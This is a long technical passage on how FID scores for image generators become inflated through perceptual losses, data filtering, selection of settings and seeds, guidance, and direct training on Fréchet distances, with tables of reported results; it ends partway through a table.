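In one-step generation, the new models lowered FID from 8.70 to 2.83 on CIFAR-10 and from 13.0 to 4.02 on 64-pixel ImageNet. This does not mean that LPIPS had made the images worse, because Song and Dhariwal also changed the dropout, the weighting of noise levels and several other parts of training. When they applied the same early improvements to every version, LPIPS still had a clear advantage over squared pixel distance. Pseudo-Huber overtook LPIPS only after they also divided the noise range into many more steps.

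All these comparisons used FID, so they cannot show how much, if at all, LPIPS artificially improved the scores. If it did, part of LPIPS's advantage over squared distance was false, and Pseudo-Huber's lead over LPIPS was larger than it looked. Song and Dhariwal cite work by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues as evidence of leakage through LPIPS, but that experiment tested a pretrained discriminator. LPIPS may leak less because it compares the output with a particular image, whereas a discriminator only requires the generated set to resemble the real one. However, a model trained with LPIPS that cannot match its target exactly may still match best the details that ImageNet classifiers respond to.

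Song and Dhariwal left StyleGAN-XL and models based on Projected FastGAN out of their comparison tables because of the risk of inflated FIDs. They kept models trained with LPIPS but labelled them.

Perceptual losses are still in use. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), which introduced the pMF generators, adds one to the main training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pMF}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{perc}}$$

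The second term compares the generator's output with the original photograph, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. It applies only at lower noise levels, because at high noise levels the output is too blurry for a useful comparison. The researchers tried both standard LPIPS and a version based on ConvNeXt. *Perceptual Flow Matching for Few-Step Generative Modeling* (2026) instead replaces the usual training comparison with one in a perceptual feature space.

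The published distances give a rough idea of the effect on pMF. The table compares its largest version with JiT-H, a multi-step generator of similar size whose standard training has no perceptual loss. The values, from Yang and colleagues, are ratios to the distance of real validation images, so lower is better:

| Feature space | pMF-H | JiT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.37 | 1.18 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.15 | 2.52 |
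| DINOv2 | 5.43 | 4.28 |
| MAE | 6.25 | 5.65 |
| SigLIP | 15.33 | 11.91 |
| CLIP | 11.68 | 20.40 |

pMF-H does worse in four of the six spaces but has less than half of JiT-H's distance with ConvNeXt. Leakage from a ConvNeXt-based loss would produce that result, but it would not obviously explain the large advantage with CLIP. The perceptual loss also did not give pMF-H a better FID than JiT-H. The two generators differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate its effect.

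Comparing pMF with generators that work in a compressed latent space would not remove the problem. Those generators usually turn their output into pixels with an autoencoder, which developers commonly train with a perceptual loss too.

### Training data filtered by a classifier

A pretrained network can also influence a generator before training begins. DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor, in *Instance Selection for GANs* (2020), used such networks to choose a GAN's training photographs. A filter based on ImageNet features may favour photographs with typical, easily recognized objects, which the GAN will then imitate.

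Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that filtering training data with an ImageNet-trained network can distort FID in the same way as a pretrained discriminator, but they did not test this. Filtering could also make FID worse when the reference is the full dataset, because it removes some of the variety in the training data. Repeating the filtering with a network that was not trained on ImageNet's labels would help separate these effects.

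### Generators trained with DINOv2

Replacing Inception with DINOv2 avoids the leakage from ImageNet labels, but many recent generators train with DINOv2. REPA adds a loss term that pulls a diffusion model's internal features toward those of a pretrained encoder. RAE generates features in a pretrained encoder's feature space and uses a separate decoder to turn them into pixels. Both use DINOv2 in their standard versions, so a Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2 could favour them, much as FID favoured Projected GAN.

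Yang and colleagues published distances for RAE-XL and for BAR-L, which builds images from discrete codes. They do not name the encoder in the copy of RAE-XL they tested, so it is an assumption that it was the standard one. These are again ratios to the distance of real validation images:

| Feature space | RAE-XL | BAR-L |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.79 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2 | 2.11 | 3.29 |
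| MAE | 3.30 | 4.20 |
| SigLIP | 3.79 | 6.60 |
| CLIP | 7.87 | 5.98 |
| Average (FDr6) | 3.26 | 3.57 |

RAE-XL's distance is 36% lower than BAR-L's with DINOv2 but 32% higher with CLIP, so the choice of feature network reverses their ranking. Leakage would explain why RAE-XL does so well with DINOv2, whose features it used in training.

But RAE-XL also leads with MAE and SigLIP, and by more with SigLIP than with DINOv2, which leakage specific to DINOv2 does not easily explain. RAE-XL may really be better at whatever these three networks' features reflect, or the networks may have overlapping features. BAR-L may also have benefited from pretrained networks in its own training, which could have improved its CLIP result. Having people compare the two generators directly could help settle the matter, but the human study by Yang and colleagues compared generators only with their own earlier versions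 or with real photographs.

REPA allows a closer comparison, because the same study includes the diffusion model SiT-XL/2 with and without it:

| Feature space | SiT-XL/2 | SiT-XL/2 with REPA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.26 | 0.85 | −33% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.02 | 1.22 | −40% |
| DINOv2 | 7.89 | 4.27 | −46% |
| MAE | 5.62 | 3.85 | −31% |
| SigLIP | 16.14 | 9.87 | −39% |
| CLIP | 17.69 | 12.65 | −28% |

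The distance falls in all six spaces, which is good evidence of a real improvement. It falls most with DINOv2, so relying on that network alone might overestimate the gain. The size of the fall varies only modestly between spaces, though, and the sampling settings also differed. The REPA version used guidance for only part of the generation process, which can affect the distances too.

A more decisive test would be to train the same generator with several encoders and measure every version in every encoder's feature space. If each version scored unusually well in the feature space of the encoder it was trained with, leakage would be the most likely explanation.

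### Real gains from pretrained features

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' result means that FID is unreliable for judging generators trained with ImageNet-pretrained networks, but they say explicitly that it does not make such pretraining "a bad idea". A pretrained network can give a generator useful information about shapes and objects that it would otherwise take much longer to learn.

Sauer and colleagues found evidence that Projected GAN's gains do not depend entirely on ImageNet labels. They trained it on images of churches, using different networks to supply the discriminator's features. Its FID was 4.40 with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels and 3.80 with one trained on CLIP's captioned images, compared with 8.43 for ordinary FastGAN. With the CLIP-trained features, Projected GAN therefore had less than half FastGAN's FID without using ImageNet labels, although its generator was also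 larger. Some leakage is still possible, since captions and ImageNet labels often name the same objects.

The faster training is also partly real. In sample images from the church experiment, recognizable structure appears early in Projected GAN's training, while the other GANs start with patches of texture. But the claim that training was up to 40 times faster is based on how soon Projected GAN matched earlier models' FIDs. If leakage lowered its FID, it matched them before its images were as good as theirs, and the real speed-up was smaller.

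For a generator of this kind, a held-out feature space must come from a network that was also not used in its discriminator, autoencoder or data filter. Such networks become harder to find as developers use more encoders in training.

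## Choosing models, settings and seeds by their score

Even developers who never train on FID use it to decide which saved copy of a generator to keep, which design to develop further and which settings to publish. Each choice optimizes FID slightly, because it keeps the option with the better score.

### Selection as weak optimization

A simple model shows how much of the resulting gain is real. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of two independent parts, its visible quality and a quirk of the metric, and that both follow bell curves, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$. If a researcher picks the candidate with the best score, the expected share of the gain that comes from quality is

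$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

About 80% of the gain is real when the candidates differ a lot in quality ($\sigma_Q=1$, $\sigma_E=0.5$), but only 14% is real when they are about equally good ($\sigma_Q=0.2$, $\sigma_E=0.5$). Selecting by score therefore becomes less reliable as a field matures and its best generators become closer in quality.

Choosing the best-scoring candidate is also a slow way to improve a score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 candidates is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better, so testing a hundred times as many candidates only about doubles the gain. An attack that follows a classifier's gradient is faster because it calculates which way to change every pixel at each step.

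In 2018, Barratt and Sharma argued that selecting models by their Inception Score (IS) has the same effect as optimizing the score directly. They observed that researchers were using IS to decide when to stop training, to tune settings and even to choose architectures, and warned that this would favour generators that tend toward adversarial examples. They expected the effect to be significant only if the field kept optimizing IS for a long time. They also cited a 2017 study by Lucic and colleagues, which found no clear evidence that any GAN was better than the others once each was tuned with enough computing power.

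Within the year, a GAN had outscored real photographs on IS by using a sampling control that doesn't involve adversarial patterns.

### Truncation in BigGAN

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN and the truncation trick. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into an image, and BigGAN is trained on numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. At sampling time, the trick redraws any number farther from zero than a chosen threshold. A threshold of 2 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.88, and a threshold of 0.5 reduces it to 0.28. Limiting the generator to the most typical inputs makes its images cleaner but more alike.

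The weights stay the same, but the scores change a great deal. These are the results for BigGAN at 256 pixels:

| Truncation setting | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 8.7 | 142.3 |
| Lowest FID | 7.7 | 178.0 |
| Same IS as real photographs | 9.3 | 233.1 |
| Highest IS | 25 | 291 |

As truncation gets stronger, IS keeps rising because it does not penalize a lack of variety within a category. FID improves at first and then gets much worse. For example, if flawed images stretch the generated set's standard deviation on one feature to 1.2, compared with 1.0 for real images, that feature contributes $(1.2-1.0)^2=0.04$ to the distance. Mild truncation can bring that to zero, but if stronger truncation cuts the standard deviation to 0.5, the contribution rises to 0.25.

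Brock and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how best to compare a generator whose scores depend on its settings with earlier generators, so they published scores at several settings. Their abstract gives an IS of 166.5 for 128-pixel images, from the setting at which the generator's IS matched that of real photographs. They could have reported an IS of 253 for the same generator, but its FID at that setting was 25 instead of 7.4.

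They also changed the training to suit the trick, because some of their larger models produced oversaturated images with truncation. Adding a penalty on the generator's weights raised the share of models that worked with truncation from 16% to 60%.

### Guidance in diffusion models

Reducing the random input does not work for diffusion models, which respond with blurry images. Dhariwal and Nichol found another control, classifier guidance, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). At each step, the generator removes some noise and also moves the image in the direction that makes a separate classifier more confident of the intended category $c$. With guidance strength $w$, the probability of an image $x$ becomes approximately

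$$\tilde p(x\mid c)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)^w$$

If a classifier assigns two equally likely images to the right category with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, guidance at $w=1$ makes the first image 1.8 times as likely as the second, and at $w=4$ more than 10 times as likely. In experiments, guidance raised precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and lowered recall.

This looks very much like the attack that Barratt and Sharma described, since it follows a classifier's gradient and raises a score computed by a classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, asked whether it improved IS and FID only because it fooled classifiers. To find out, they removed the classifier. They trained one diffusion model both with category labels and, by randomly leaving the labels out, without them. If $\epsilon(z,c)$ is the noise that the model predicts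 in a noisy image $z$ when it has the label, and $\epsilon(z)$ is its prediction without the label, the guided prediction is

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c)-w\,\epsilon(z)$$

The method exaggerates whatever difference the label makes. The results for 128-pixel ImageNet images, with 256 sampling steps, were:

| Guidance strength $w$ | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
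| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

The scores follow the same pattern as with truncation. As $w$ rises from 0 to 1, the IS more than triples, while the FID ends near its starting value. A researcher choosing by FID would pick $w=0.3$, while one choosing by IS would pick a $w$ of 4 or more.

### What became of the 2018 prediction

Ho and Salimans conclude that a generator can improve both scores without attacking a classifier. In their formula, the difference between the two predictions approximates the gradient of a classifier implied by the generator itself, though in general it is not the exact gradient of any classifier. The implied classifier is also not Inception or a network trained like it.

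Strong guidance visibly produces clearer objects, saturated colours and less variety, whereas adversarial changes are invisible. In the human study by Stein and colleagues, people mistook images from the strongly guided version of DiT-XL-2 for real ones more often than images from any other ImageNet generator, despite its poor FID.

Barratt and Sharma were right that selection would push IS past the score of real images, but mostly wrong about how. In their one-dimensional example, the best-scoring generator scores higher than the real data because it leaves out every ambiguous case, and truncation and guidance have a milder version of this effect. FID, which limits the loss of variety, also replaced IS as the main metric, so the long period of optimizing IS that they had in mind never quite happened. Researchers do get adversarial-looking images with very high scores when they train on the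 score directly.

### Choosing the setting with the lowest FID

Developers now routinely pick the guidance strength that gives the lowest FID. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports a lowest FID of 3.21 at a strength of 1.3, where 1 means no guidance. That corresponds to $w=0.3$, the best value in the table above. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) compares guidance methods at the lowest FID each reaches within a grid of settings, though it also plots results over the whole range.

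Choosing by score is reasonable if every method gets the same amount of tuning. Otherwise, a method tuned over a finer grid has more chances to get a low score. The practice also means that a published FID is the lowest of many trials, and that the published setting may not produce the most convincing pictures, as the human study found for DiT-XL-2.

### More sampling steps and a worse FID

In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim investigated why extra sampling steps worsen the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which a loss of variety does not easily explain. They took the captions of 30,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset and generated one image per caption, using between 15 and 50 steps. As with stronger guidance, more steps worsened FID but raised ImageReward, a score from a network trained on human preferences.

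To find the source of the increase, they split FID into parts. The Fréchet distance equals the average squared distance that points must travel when the cheapest possible map $T$ turns the real images' bell curve into the generated images' one. The part of that movement along a single direction $u$ in feature space is

$$\mathrm{FD}(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[(u^{\top}(x-T(x)))^2\big]$$

The FID is the sum of these parts over 2,048 perpendicular directions. At 50 steps the FID was 14.6. One direction accounted for 24.0% of it, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%.

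To interpret the main direction in Inception's feature space, the researchers wrote a pair of opposite descriptions for each of 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each concept, they used CLIP to find the 10% of COCO photographs closest to each description and calculated the difference between the two groups' average Inception features. They then looked for a small combination of these differences that reproduced the main direction. Simplicity of composition had by far the largest weight. The generated images were simpler than the photographs and became even simpler as the number of steps rose. About two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the main direction.

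The name given to the direction is less certain than the measurements, because the best combination of concepts matched the direction with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Lee and Kim found that the simplicity concept alone accounted for 10.9% of the FID and about two fifths of the increase. They also found a similar main direction in DINOv2's feature space, where it accounted for 14.0% of the distance, so the mismatch is not unique to Inception.

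FID correctly reflects that the generated scenes are simpler than COCO's, but it is a mistake to treat the increase as a loss of image quality. However, ImageReward is also a learned score, and some of its rise could come from a taste for simple compositions among the people whose preferences it was trained on.

Whether a change improves or worsens FID can depend on the reference images. With more steps, FID got worse on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, improved on two collections of faces, and hardly changed on images chosen for their looks. Each time, the average features of the generated images moved in a similar direction, away from photographs of busy scenes and toward portraits, which usually have one subject. A developer who chose the number of steps by FID would therefore prefer fewer steps with COCO and more with faces. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*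 recommends tightly clustered reference sets such as FFHQ for this reason, but a set of faces is of little use for judging a generator of general scenes.

### Changes in FID without a change of method

Some of the score differences that researchers select on come from chance. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez trained the diffusion model SiT-B/2 on ImageNet 25 times, changing only the seeds, the numbers that start the random number generators. They generated 10 sets of images with each network, without guidance. The 250 FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

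Retraining moved FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images did. Further experiments varied one source of randomness at a time:

| What varied | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Only the noise used to generate images | 0.14 |
| Order of the training images | 0.22 |
| Starting weights | 0.29 |
| Noise added to images during training | 0.34 |
| All three training sources | 0.44 |

An error bar based on repeated sampling from one network therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty. The standard deviation between training runs stayed at roughly 1–2% of the average FID across four model sizes and up to 2 million training steps.

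Choosing the luckiest of the 25 networks by its average over 10 samples would lower FID from 34.74 to 33.75, or 2.8%. That network does have a lower FID, but the improvement is not evidence that the method is better. The effect is larger when measured in training time. The luckiest SiT-XL network needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after 2 million, so a paper could report a twofold speed-up by comparing two seeds of the same method. For the two smallest models, the factor was 1.25.

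Guidance changes which seeds score best. When Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance strength separately for every network and sample, the average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4 and the relative spread between networks halved, to 0.67%. But 8 of the 25 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. Early rankings also predict final ones poorly. The rank correlation between networks' FIDs at 200,000 steps and at 2 million was only 0.39 to 0.61, depending on model size.

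The researchers advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive, and elsewhere suggest a threshold of 3–4% for a single run. The higher threshold is safer when each method has been trained once, because with a spread of 1.3%, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8%. These figures come from one family of diffusion models on ImageNet, and other generators may vary more or less.

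Sample size adds an error that repeated runs do not average out. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias from a finite sample differs between generators, for IS as well as FID. The first term of FID shows how this can happen. If $\hat\mu_g$ is the average of $N$ generated images' features, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2=\|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)}{N}$$

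The extra term is larger for a generator with more varied output. The covariance term, which contributes most of the bias, also depends on the generator. Scoring every generator on 50,000 images therefore does not make the comparison exact. Chong and Forsyth extrapolate from the scores of finite samples to estimate the score that an infinite sample would give. They call all ordinary comparisons by FID or IS unreliable. That is too strong for large gaps, since extrapolation did not change the ranking of generators in the study by Stein and colleagues.

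Image resizing, which brings every picture to Inception's input size, can matter more. Some common programs shrink a picture by skipping pixels without first averaging their neighbours, which turns fine detail into false patterns (aliasing). According to the survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), Parmar and colleagues found that such choices can produce vastly different FIDs, and released a standard program, clean-fid, to remove the inconsistency. Lee and Kim report differences of several FID points on identical images. Dufour and colleagues add that resizing and JPEG compression can shift FID by as much as the gains that papers claim as state of the art. When a researcher compares a new score with one copied from another paper, the difference may therefore come from resizing rather than from the models.

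### Generated images that outscore photographs

After years of this selection, many generators have a better FID than real photographs. Yang and colleagues scored generators and validation photographs with the same program, so differences in resizing or sample size cannot explain the result:

| Images | FID | IS | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 232.2 | 1.00 |
| SiT-XL | 2.12 | 256.7 | 8.44 |
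| Drift-L (latent) | 1.53 | 257.2 | 10.92 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 298.3 | 3.04 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 261.0 | 3.26 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 281.9 | 3.57 |

An FID below 1.68 means that the generated images are closer to the training photographs in their Inception statistics than the validation photographs are. This can happen because developers fit generators to the training photographs and then pick settings that bring the generated images' statistics closer to theirs, while nobody chose the validation photographs that way. But it doesn't mean that the generated images are more realistic than photographs. On average over six feature spaces, BAR-L's distance from the training set is 3.57 times that of the validation photographs.

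People also preferred the photographs in the study by Yang and colleagues, in which 17 participants cast 2,929 votes on pairs of nine-image grids. But the researchers ran each generator with the settings that gave its best FID, and settings chosen for appearance might have narrowed the gap.

The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little. RAE-XL and REPA-E differ by 0.9% in FID, which is within the variation that a change of seed could produce. The larger differences are beyond chance, but only some of them hold up in other feature spaces. The next table gives each generator's distance as a multiple of the validation photographs' distance, with the change from SiT-XL in brackets:

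| Feature space | SiT-XL | REPA-E | Drift-L (latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.26 | 0.70 (−44%) | 0.91 (−28%) |
| ConvNeXt | 2.02 | 1.28 (−37%) | 2.03 (0%) |
| DINOv2 | 7.89 | 2.44 (−69%) | 10.35 (+31%) |
| MAE | 5.62 | 2.52 (−55%) | 6.51 (+16%) |
| SigLIP | 16.14 | 5.04 (−69%) | 24.12 (+49%) |
| CLIP | 17.69 | 6.28 (−64%) | 21.59 (+22%) |

REPA-E's improvement over SiT-XL looks real. Its Fréchet distance fell in all six feature spaces, and it fell more in four of them than in Inception's, the opposite of what inflation would produce. REPA-E trains with features from a pretrained encoder, so leakage may partly explain one of the large falls, but it would not easily explain all of them.

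Drift-L's FID is 28% lower than SiT-XL's, but in the same check its distance is about the same with ConvNeXt and larger in the other four spaces. Drift-L makes an image in one pass through the network, whereas SiT-XL needs 500. That is a real advance in speed, but the lower FID wrongly suggests that the images are better too. These distances cannot show whether selection, the training method or something else lowered the FID.

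FID can also fail to show progress. PixNerd-XL, another diffusion model, has an FID of 2.10, almost the same as SiT-XL's, but a much better FDr6 of 5.01.

Such reversals are exceptions, and FID and FDr6 generally agree. Across the 22 generator results in Yang and colleagues' main comparison, excluding the generators they themselves trained on Fréchet distances, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.65, rising to about 0.82 without the two versions of Drift-L. Most of the progress that researchers selected by FID therefore also appears in the broader measure, FDr6, even though FID can no longer show how far generated images remain from photographs.

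## Training a generator directly on FID

Training a generator on FID lowers the score much faster than selecting models by it, because every training step adjusts all of the generator's weights to reduce FID. This is possible because the FID formula is differentiable. However, estimating FID takes tens of thousands of images, which made training on it difficult, and until 2026 researchers used it almost entirely for evaluation.

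### Why a training batch is too small

A training step usually processes between 64 and 1,024 images, but Inception computes 2,048 features for each image. A covariance matrix estimated from so few images has no variance in at least half of the directions in feature space. A proper estimate at every step would require generating 50,000 images and backpropagating through all of them, which takes far too much computation.

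Estimates from small batches are also biased in a harmful direction. Suppose there are $d$ independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, and the generated features are the same except that their standard deviation is $s$. The true Fréchet distance is $d(1-s)^2$, which is lowest at $s=1$. In a batch of $B$ images, with $B$ much smaller than $d$, only about $B$ directions show any variance, and the expected estimate is approximately

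$$d\,(1+s^2)-2s\sqrt{dB}$$

The estimated FID is lowest at $s=\sqrt{B/d}$, where $s$ is the generator's spread relative to the correct value, $B$ is the batch size and $d$ is the number of features. With 128 images and 2,048 features, a generator trained on these estimates would cut its spread to a quarter of the correct value. Inception's features are correlated, which should make the effect milder, but small batches still push the generator towards too little variety.

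### An early attempt with batches of 128

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, trained on small batches anyway. Their main contribution was speed. The slowest part of the formula is the square root of a 2,048-by-2,048 table, which took about 10 seconds on their workstation. They wrote the generated images' covariance as $\Sigma_g=CC^{\top}$, where $C$ has one column per image, and used the fact that $CC^{\top}\Sigma_r$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ as the much smaller table $C^{\top}\Sigma_rC$:

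$$\mathrm{Tr}\,(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}=\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i\big(C^{\top}\Sigma_rC\big)}$$

For a batch of 128 images, the new table is only 128 by 128. Computing FID took 0.23 seconds instead of 12.15, which saves 13 days over 100,000 training steps. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* classifies the result, FastFID, as an optimization method rather than a new metric.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj added FID to the ordinary training loss of three GANs, scaled so that it would not overwhelm the discriminator's part. They trained each GAN three times with FID and three times without, and measured FID on validation data:

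| GAN | Dataset | FID, ordinary training | FID, trained partly on FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | CIFAR-10 | 21.81 | 11.48 |
| DCGAN | CelebA | 15.67 | 11.03 |
| SAGAN | ImageNet | 129.48 | 97.64 |

SNGAN's new score beat the published CIFAR-10 scores of two later and better designs, SAGAN (13.4) and BigGAN (14.73).

The effect on the images depended on the rest of the training. When the researchers trained Glow, a generator that has no discriminator, partly on FID, its images developed unrealistic artifacts. They suspected that a discriminator would have learned to detect and penalize these artifacts. To test this, they removed SNGAN's discriminator after 1,000 steps and continued training on FID alone, and artifacts appeared again.

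They then took a trained BigGAN, discarded its discriminator and tracked 64 of its images while training the generator on FID. All 64 changed visibly. A beakless bird gained something like a beak, and headless dogs gained ears, eyes or a whole head, though some dogs ended up with two heads. FID's formula may explain both the added parts and the extra heads. If one of Inception's features responds to heads, a generator that makes too few can lower its FID by adding more, and the feature's average doesn't depend on which dogs get them.

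This is evidence that a gradient from FID can add meaningful content and not just invisible patterns, but the set-up was unusual. To keep training stable, the researchers fixed the input noise and adjusted only the generator's first two layers. They point out that fixed noise makes FID easier to fool. Early layers mostly control large-scale content, so adjusting only those layers may have kept out fine adversarial patterns. The researchers used neither human raters nor a second network, and concluded that it remained unclear when training on FID improves images. They also asked others to label any model trained this way, to keep comparisons fair.

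### How FD-loss works

In April 2026 Yang and colleagues solved the batch problem by using many more images to estimate the distance than to compute the gradient. Their method, FD-loss, fine-tunes a trained generator on the Fréchet distance alone. It uses real images only to compute the means and covariances of their features, once, before fine-tuning starts.

Before training starts, the original generator makes 50,000 images, which supply starting values for the mean $\mu$ and the second moment $M$, the average product of every pair of features. Each step then generates a new batch, usually of 1,024 images, computes the batch's own averages and blends them in:

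$$\mu\leftarrow\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M\leftarrow\beta M+(1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}},\qquad \Sigma=M-\mu\mu^{\top}$$

The method averages second moments because averaging the batches' covariances would miss differences between batches. If a feature is always −1 in one batch and always 1 in the next, its variance within each batch is 0. But its second moment is 1 in each batch and its mean across both batches is 0, which gives the correct variance of 1.

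The updated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ go into the usual FID formula. The calculation treats the contributions of earlier batches as constant, so the gradient passes only through the current batch, which has a weight of 0.1% at the standard $\beta=0.999$. If the generator did not change, the running averages would be about as precise as an estimate from two million images.

To train on several networks at once, FD-loss divides each distance by its own current value:

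$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i}{\mathrm{sg}(\mathrm{FD}_i)+c}$$

The sg operator means that training treats the denominator as a constant, and $c = 0.01$ prevents division by zero. A 1% reduction in distance therefore counts almost equally in every feature space. Without the division, the ConvNeXt distance would dominate the loss, because real validation photographs have a distance of 56.87 in ConvNeXt's feature space and 0.04 in MAE's.

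Yang and colleagues also tried a queue, which stores the features of the most recent images and computes the statistics from all of them. They compared the options by training the one-step generator pMF-B on Inception's features:

| Source of the statistics | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Current batch only | 3.84 | 17.06 |
| Queue of 5,000 images | 1.05 | 11.89 |
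| Queue of 50,000 images | 0.89 | 10.91 |
| Queue of 500,000 images | 1.22 | 17.67 |
| Running average, $\beta=0.9$ | 0.98 | 11.19 |
| Running average, $\beta=0.999$ | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| Running average, $\beta=0.9999$ | 0.98 | 11.63 |

Training on the current batch alone made the generator worse in all six feature spaces. This is consistent with the results from 2020. The GANs at that time produced images much further from the real ones, so even a crude signal could help, and a discriminator was also guiding the training.

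The queue of 500,000 is a clear case of inflation. FID fell by 63% while FDr6 rose by 29%, and the generator made its images in one step before and after. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outdated features, which describe what the generator used to produce. That can't be the whole explanation, because the running average that worked best used even older statistics, about 1,000 batches old on average compared with about 240 in this queue. The sudden removal of old batches from a queue might also matter, but they did not test this.

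Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing method in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, also criticize the reliance on old batches. They generate 5,120 new images for every step instead. To test the effect of matching only means and covariances, they trained a small generator on the Fréchet distance, using points on a spiral embedded in 64 dimensions. The generator never reproduced the spiral, whatever the batch size.

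### Gains in one-step generators

Training pMF-B on Inception alone lowered its distance in all six feature spaces. Training it on SigLIP alone gave a very different pattern. The values are ratios to the distance of real validation images:

| Feature space | Before | Trained on Inception | Trained on SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.98 | 0.48 (−76%) | 4.60 (+132%) |
| ConvNeXt | 1.93 | 1.26 (−35%) | 2.69 (+39%) |
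| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 (−26%) | 4.27 (−58%) |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 (−38%) | 9.09 (−34%) |
| SigLIP | 31.03 | 26.02 (−16%) | 3.61 (−88%) |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 (−10%) | 10.84 (−53%) |
| Average (FDr6) | 13.70 | 10.81 (−21%) | 5.85 (−57%) |

The Inception-trained version looks like a real improvement that FID exaggerates. Its FID fell by 76%, while the distances measured with the other five networks, none of which were used in its training, fell by 10% to 38%. Yang and colleagues also judge its images to be better than the original ones. They add that it is "not necessarily perceptually stronger" than other generators with FIDs of 1.0 to 1.5, although its FID is lower, at 0.81.

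The SigLIP-trained version has an FID of 7.71, more than twice the original's, so anyone choosing by FID would reject it. Yet in the published samples, its objects have better structure than those of the Inception-trained version. Its Fréchet distance also fell by more than half when measured with DINOv2 and CLIP features. DINOv2 is the more independent check, because CLIP was trained similarly to SigLIP.

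The same thing happened with other recent networks:

| Networks used in training | FID | IS | CLIP ratio | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 254.6 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 294.5 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 281.0 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 347.1 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 344.0 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 399.4 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
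| SigLIP and Inception | 0.89 | 307.5 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 307.8 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Among the versions trained on a single network, the order by FID is almost exactly the reverse of the order by FDr6. Part of the rise in FID may reflect a real loss of variety. The versions trained on DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP combine a high IS with a poor FID, as do strongly guided diffusion models, which have lost variety. Measuring recall would help show whether these versions have lost it too.

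A generator can improve in the other spaces while keeping a good FID. The version trained on three networks has almost the same FID as the Inception-trained one, and its distance from the training set fell by more than half when measured with each of three networks not used in its training (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP). After longer training, its recall rose from 0.52 to 0.64, while its precision fell from 0.81 to 0.77. Real validation photographs have a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.75, so much of the improvement seems to come from added variety.

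### Gains and inflation in multi-step generators

Yang and colleagues also used FD-loss to turn JiT, which normally needs 50 steps and 200 passes through the network, into a one-step generator. They ran JiT once on pure noise, treated the output as a finished image, and trained the model to reduce the Fréchet distance. Training on Inception features alone lowered the FID of JiT-L's one-step images from 291.59 to 0.77, without a discriminator or a multi-step model to imitate.

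The table compares three families of generators. Each uses its usual number of steps before training and one step afterwards. The iMF generators work in one step, like pMF, but in a compressed latent space.

| Generator | FID before | FID, Inception-trained | FDr6 before | FDr6, Inception-trained | FDr6, trained on three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.31 | 0.77 | 13.70 | 10.66 | 3.50 |
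| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.87 | 4.86 | 1.89 |
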